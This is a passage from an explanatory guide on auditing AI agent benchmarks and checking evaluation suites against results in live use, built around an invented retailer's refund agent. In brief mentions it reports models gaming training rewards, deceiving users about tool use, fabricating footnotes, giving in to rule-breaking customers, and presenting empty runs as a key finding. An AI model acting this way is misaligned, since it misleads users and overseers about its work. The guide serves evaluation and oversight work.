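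Models can pass some broken problems. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 problems. If 27.4% to 34.1% are broken, a model that passed every sound problem and nothing else would score only 66% to 73%. At least 8 to 14 points of the best score must have come from broken problems. Some of these passes are probably due to weak tests, and on other problems models may have guessed or remembered unstated requirements.

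In February, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of contamination, and had recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation along with the audit, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual problems. Other people therefore can't check them or recalculate scores without the broken problems.

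Faults are common elsewhere too, although estimates of how common are rough. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model inspected 34,285 cases from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of them. In a test on Terminal-Bench, 58% of the method's findings exactly matched faults that the maintainers had fixed independently. Some of the other findings were real faults that the maintainers had missed, but the 25.7% is still closer to the share of cases that are suspicious than to the share that are broken. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's latest reviews rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. Four others did not provide enough information for a verdict.

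### An audit procedure

The invented retailer could audit its suite in six steps:

1. Run the reference answer through every case, along with an answer that should fail.
2. Use code to flag cases that show any of the signs in the table above. It should also flag runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and passes that took suspiciously few steps.
3. Have a language model compare the request, the reference answer, the grader and the environment for each case, and quote any lines that conflict.
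4. Read transcripts from the flagged cases and from a random sample of the others, including runs that passed.
5. Ask two experts to judge each suspect case independently, before they see why it was flagged.
6. Repair the cause, run both answers from step 1 again, and have the suite's owner approve the change.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend reading the unusual runs in step 2, among others, in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and other groups. They also recommend sampling cases that a model-based check did not flag, because that is the only way to find out what the check misses.

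Comparing the parts of a case, as in step 3, can reveal faults that experts overlook when each part seems reasonable by itself. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, did this for ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, and its developers confirmed 12 faults. In one case, the task was to list drugs as chemical codes, but the grader searched for the drugs' names. In another, the instructions specified one file of heart recordings, but the reference answer used a different one. Both cases had passed several rounds of expert review. Using five models to check 50 cases from another benchmark cost less than $15.

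The repair in step 6 needs as much care as the diagnosis. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs only loosened a test until the rejected answer passed. If the retailer's judge wrongly fails a message that says "your Visa", for example, accepting any message that contains the word "refund" would correct that result but weaken the test. Rerunning the test on the answer that should fail would expose the mistake.

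### How far to trust automatic flags

Language models find many faulty cases but also flag sound ones. In the τ-bench audit, GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were false alarms. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. A separate team at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 cases by hand, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41.

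Accuracy also depends on the type of fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) had two models search transcripts for four types of fault and compared the results with human judgements. The best F1 score was 0.74, for answers an agent could guess, and the worst was 0.14, for broken tools. Commands often fail for ordinary reasons, and the models did not know which obstacles the test's designers had intended. In the refund suite, a declined payment could be a broken tool or a deliberate part of the case, so the model needs the case's notes as well as the transcript.

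Some faults, such as an error in the grading code, never appear in a transcript. Buchanan and colleagues tried their audit method on 34 randomly chosen cases from a different collection, whose maintainers then reviewed all 34 by hand. Of the 14 cases the method flagged, 12 were faulty. The method missed an incorrect reference answer, a grader that could give different verdicts on the same work, and two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 cases. Graders used for many cases should therefore have their own tests.

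Mohl and colleagues calculate how many transcripts an auditor must read without finding a fault to be reasonably sure that fewer than 5% contain one. Assuming that people detect 80% of faults and models detect 50%, human auditors must read about 75 transcripts and a model about 120. These figures fit the 3/n rule for failures that never appear, adjusted for missed faults, since 3/(75 × 0.8) and 3/(120 × 0.5) both equal 5%. As with that rule, each transcript should come from a different case.

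### Selective repair and the CORE-Bench score

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark's hardest version rose from 42% to 95% in about a week. Most of the increase came from replacing the benchmark team's standard scaffold with Claude Code, which raised the score to 78%, and was unrelated to faulty cases.

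The other 17 points came from correcting the grading. The team had run each case three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Anthropic gives the example of 96.12, which failed because the grader expected 96.124991…. Other cases had more than one valid interpretation. The team regraded eight cases by hand and removed one because a dataset it needed was no longer online.

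The team missed these problems when the best agents scored around 20%, because few answers were good enough to expose them. A suite therefore needs another audit when its scores rise sharply, even if nobody has changed the cases.

But the corrected score is not comparable with the others, because the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a hand-checked score for only the top entry, Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next best, has an automatic score of 62.2%. That is 33 points below Opus's hand-checked score and 16 below its automatic one. Sonnet may also have lost marks for correct answers, so neither figure reliably measures the gap.

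The invented retailer could make the same mistake while testing a new agent. Suppose the old and new agents each handle 80 of 100 cases correctly, but overly strict graders reject 10 of each agent's correct answers, so both score 70%. The team reads the new agent's 30 failures, finds the 10 grading errors and corrects them. The new agent now scores 80% and the old one 70%, although they are equally good.

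Reading only failures also pushes scores upwards, because reviewers never find the passes that should have been failures. In the easier versions of CORE-Bench, Mohl and colleagues found questions about a graph whose answers were visible in the code that draws it, so an agent could pass without running the analysis.

The retailer can avoid both biases by reviewing passes and failures from every agent it compares, with the agents' names hidden. It should then score all the agents on the repaired cases. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions of Terminal-Bench. The overall order barely changed, but some scores changed by as much as 12 points and some agents' ranks shifted by as many as three places. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Some repairs had made tests stricter, and many other repairs helped only agents that could solve hard tasks.

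### Versions, owners and retired cases

A suite needs someone responsible for these repairs. Anthropic tried several arrangements and had the most success with a dedicated team that maintains the shared software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the cases. The retailer is smaller and could name one owner. Repairing a held-out case means reading it, so the person who already runs the held-out set would be a good choice.

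Every change to a case or grader should produce a new version number and a log entry that records what changed and why. Agents should be compared on the same version. Suppose the current agent passes 84% of version 1, but only 81% of version 2, after the owner has repaired some cases and replaced others. If a new agent passes 85% of version 2, it is 4 points better than the current one, not 1. If the owner changed only a grader, the harness can regrade saved results from the old agent. A change to the request, the policy or the environment requires new runs.

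Mastered cases can move to the regression set, unless they belong to the random sample of routine requests. The retailer should copy mastered cases from that sample into the regression set and leave the originals in place, because removing requests that the agent always handles well would make the sample underestimate how often the agent succeeds with customers.

When a policy changes, the owner should rewrite each affected case if customers will still make that kind of request, and retire it if they won't. For example, if the retailer stops selling gift cards and the last ones expire, the owner can retire the gift-card cases. The owner should archive retired cases with the date and the reason, so that an auditor can check that none were removed because the agent kept failing them.

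New cases come from failures in live use and from the transcripts that auditors read. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, examined 13 sound airline cases in which the customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores for passing all five runs. If the retailer's reviewers saw its agent give in to a persistent customer, they could add that conversation to the development cases and write different ones for the held-out set.

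Ganhotra argues that private suites need the same published record as public benchmarks. The record would list what reviewers removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and what the owner did to prevent leaks. If some cases are more trustworthy than others, it would also include a separate score for the more trustworthy ones. The retailer could give this record and the pass rates to whoever approves a release.

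## Checking the suite against results in use

A release test is used to predict how a system will perform in use. If a new version of the invented retailer's refund agent fails 25% of the disputed cases in the held-out set, the retailer expects it to fail about a quarter of customers' disputes too. Comparing that prediction with results in use is the most direct check on the suite's construct validity. The retailer can make this comparison in two stages, starting with a trial that no customer sees.

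### Running the new version silently

In a silent run, or shadow run, the new version receives a copy of each live request while the old version keeps answering the customer. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for software that forecasts drug sales, includes a silent run after tests on invented data and a replay of historical records. During this stage, the software works on live data, but planners do not use its forecasts.

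A silent run needs more care with an agent that can spend money. If the new version could reach the real refund tool, some customers would get two refunds. The retailer has to connect the new version to a substitute tool that records the attempted refund and returns a realistic reply.

The conversation is a harder problem because the customer is answering the old version, as in a saved transcript. The retailer can grade the new version's next action at each point in the real conversation, but it can't see how the customer would have reacted to it.

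A silent run still covers things a suite may lack, such as this week's mix of requests, slow replies from the order database, and complaints nobody thought to write a case about. Specialists can mark a random sample of both versions' decisions without knowing which version made them.

### Releasing it to a random share of customers

Next, the retailer gives the new version to a random 10% of customers. It should randomize by customer rather than by request, because if the agent refuses a customer's refund, the customer may try again and reach the other version.

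In a month, the new version would handle about 3,600 routine requests, 360 disputes and 40 requests with signs of fraud. Specialists cannot mark them all, so they mark random samples of the first two kinds and every suspicious request. Suppose they find the following:

| Kind of request | Failure rate in the suite | Live requests marked | Failures | Live failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
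| Routine | 4% | 300 | 13 | 4.3% | 2.5% to 7.3% |
| Disputed | 25% | 200 | 74 | 37% | 31% to 44% |
| Signs of fraud | 35% | 40 | 15 | 37.5% | 24% to 53% |

The forecast for routine requests was good. The forecast for fraud may also have been good, but 40 requests are too few to tell. The forecast for disputes was too optimistic. If that forecast came from 200 cases, the 12-point gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

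The suite may still have shown which version was better. Suppose the old version failed 30% of disputes in the suite and 42% of a similar live sample. The suite would then have understated both versions' failure rates by 12 points but shown the 5-point difference between them correctly. The retailer could trust the suite to compare versions, but would need the live figures to decide how many staff to assign to correcting mistakes.

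Even that conclusion needs more data. With 200 marked disputes for each version, the live difference of 5 points has a standard error of about 4.9 points. Specialists would have to mark about 1,500 disputes per version to give the comparison an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The new version handles 360 disputes a month and would take about four months to reach that number, so the retailer might give it a larger share of customers once the early results look safe.

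### What a mismatch can mean

A gap like the one for disputes has at least four possible causes:

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic has changed | A courier starts leaving most parcels with neighbours | Reweight the suite's results to match the new mix |
| The graders are wrong | The judge model passes explanations that specialists reject | Run the suite's graders on the live sample and compare their verdicts with the specialists' |
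| A kind of case is missing | Customers send videos, and the suite has only photographs | Look for live failures that resemble nothing in the suite |
| Customers behave differently from simulated ones | Real customers stop replying when the agent asks for a second document | Compare live conversations with the suite's transcripts |

Changed traffic is the easiest to check. Suppose the new version fails 45% of disputes about parcels left with neighbours and 20% of all other disputes. If a fifth of the suite's disputes are about parcels left with neighbours, the failure rate on the suite is 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 20% = 25%. If three fifths of live disputes are about such parcels, the expected live rate is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 20% = 35%. The change in mix would then account for 10 of the 12 points.

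If the new version already failed about 36% of disputes in the silent run, the way customers respond to it can't explain much of the gap.

### When the grader's standard is too low

The March 2026 study checked SWE-bench Verified's grader against the judgment of open-source maintainers, who would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed work by five models on 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, from three projects, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change.

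For 27 problems, the maintainers also reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, and they found a valid one for only one problem. So nearly all the tests' mistakes in this sample favoured the models. But OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in about a third of the hard problems it reviewed, so 27 problems may be too few to show how often tests reject valid changes.

The models' test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' approval rate. That would be worrying for anyone who uses the benchmark to track progress, but the evidence is weak. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

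### When people use the system differently

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, compared models working alone with people using the same models. Its 1,298 UK participants read descriptions of medical situations and said what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they would normally use at home.

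| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure, partly because they often left out details the model needed. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

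All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, and someone who is really ill might describe their symptoms more or less fully. But the size of the gap is a good reason not to use a model's score on complete, well-written cases to predict how well its users will do.

### Simulated customers at Nubank

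Simulated customers can be more useful when the simulation is built around one company's agent. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real results for an agent that handles card deliveries at the bank Nubank. For each of four deployed versions, they collected 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones. A language model played the customer, and the simulator also invented the replies from the bank's systems. A judge model checked every conversation for five kinds of fault, such as failing to reissue a card.

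The four versions' simulated and real scores were highly correlated, but with only four versions, a random ranking would get their order right one time in 24. Alcobaça and colleagues had also set up the simulator using other real conversations with the same agent, so the result does not show how well it would predict an unfamiliar agent's scores. And because the same judge marked both the simulated and the real conversations, a fault it tends to miss would not show up in either score.

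The bank then used simulation to decide which versions to try on customers. In an A/B test, it compared the old agent with a new one that handles a wider range of card requests. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points. A satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of detractors, rose by 36.69 points.

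Later, the team wanted to replace the new agent's model with an open-weight one, which anyone can download. It screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In a second A/B test, this model raised the share of sessions completed without a person by another 8.82 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in satisfaction.

These results are good evidence that the process found better agents. They are weaker evidence that simulation rejects the right versions, because customers never used the ones that failed the screening, and some of those might have done well. A company could check by running a few rejected versions silently, so that their decisions affect nobody. Two of the paper's contributors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

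### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI says it forecasts a new model's failure rates by replaying recent real conversations. It removes the old model's reply from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. Graders count how often the replacements contain each kind of failure. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can compare the forecast with the observed rate.

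*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports forecasts of how often models in the GPT-5 series would show 20 kinds of failure, including producing sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

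Among failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether the failure would become more or less common 84% of the time. On the kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time and the tests 54%. Those tests consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, so a suite built mainly from past failures may be a poor guide to how often a new version will fail.

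Predicting the rate itself was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst one for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1:

| | Rate per 100,000 replies | Equivalent in 40,000 refund requests |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1.7 | fewer than 1 |
| Observed | 35.2 | about 14 |

For GPT-5.4, the replays did not beat, on average, a forecast that every failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. They did better on failures whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were closer for 8 of 11, than on the rest, where they were closer for only 3 of 9. A company that makes a small change to its agent may therefore learn little more from a replay than from last month's failure rate, but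 a replay is probably worth the effort if it switches to a very different model.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own live conversations. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference in failure rates had to come from the replay itself, for example from tools that returned different results. These flaws in the replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of live conditions, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

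The retailer can run the same test before it trusts its harness. Suppose its current agent failed 5% of last month's routine requests but fails only 2% when the harness replays them. The agent hasn't improved, so the harness is probably easier than the live service, perhaps because its copy of the order database never times out.

The replay method regenerates only one reply, so it does not show how the customer would have responded or whether the agent would have recovered from a mistake. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they tried simulating several turns, but they were studying ChatGPT and excluded conversations with attached files. Their finding may not apply to an agent that handles refund disputes, where a case may depend on a photograph and five tool calls.

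An organisation without its own records could start with public conversations. In a companion study, OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The forecasts were weaker than those from recent private conversations, but still informative. People who agree to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and some of the WildChat conversations are several years old.

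### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs, and its benchmark index gives a public score to compare with the results. It started in February 2026 with three of one researcher's tasks, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). No model did any of them acceptably:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model. The page worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's.
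- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey results. After about forty comments from the researcher, it still had so many small errors that starting again seemed easier.
- ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of a finished article into a publishing system, then made up the footnotes.

By October, the group had a larger set of 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain that each of six models received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. People then graded the results using the standard Epoch applies to its employees.

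*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The work on every task would still have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

The 65% is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In a pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report like that could meet the criteria for layout, statistics and clear writing even though its main conclusion was wrong.

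The remaining faults also take time to find. An editor who receives a report that fails a third of its criteria doesn't know which ones, so they have to check the whole report. For some tasks, checking may take as long as doing the work from scratch.

In November, Hong reported results for newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two nearly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, where Fable 5.2 has a record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11). The two measures also differed in October, when GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but about level with it on Epoch's work.

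Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor. The grade therefore depends on whose standard the grader applies, and an organisation that would otherwise hire a contractor might reasonably use the model. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason to grade such tasks by hand.

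A small set of tasks gives only a rough measure of the gap between two models. Suppose one model scores an average of 17 points more than another over 11 tasks, and the standard deviation of the difference across tasks is 25 points. The standard error is 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 34 points. The result would also depend heavily on which tasks Epoch chose. Epoch can use these scores to decide what to delegate, but they are weak evidence about which model would be better for a law firm or a retailer.

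The set also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping such a task keeps the test useful for finding what models can't do, but it lowers the average score. A model that averages 65% on 11 tasks and scores 100% on a twelfth would average about 68% across all 12. An estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do therefore needs to include the charting task.

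### Monitoring after release

A forecast that was accurate in the first month can become wrong as customers, policies and fraud tricks change, so the retailer should keep marking a random sample of live requests. If the agent fails 4% of routine requests and specialists mark 300 a month, they should find about 12 failures. If the failure rate stayed at 4%, they would find 20 or more in about 2% of months, so a count that high is worth investigating.

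Monitoring also finds failures that no case covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods and first given to a limited number of OpenAI staff. The model failed in ways that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access.

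The retailer can start with its own staff too, by having them pose as customers and send the agent requests. Staff will not behave quite like customers. For example, those who know the returns policy may write unusually clear messages. But they can stop a faulty payment before it costs anything.

For each release, the retailer should record the suite's version number, the failure rate it forecast for each kind of request and the rate it later observed. One release is too little evidence to judge the suite, as the invented figures for fraud show. After eight or ten releases, the retailer could see whether its forecasts for disputes are always too optimistic, and by roughly how much.
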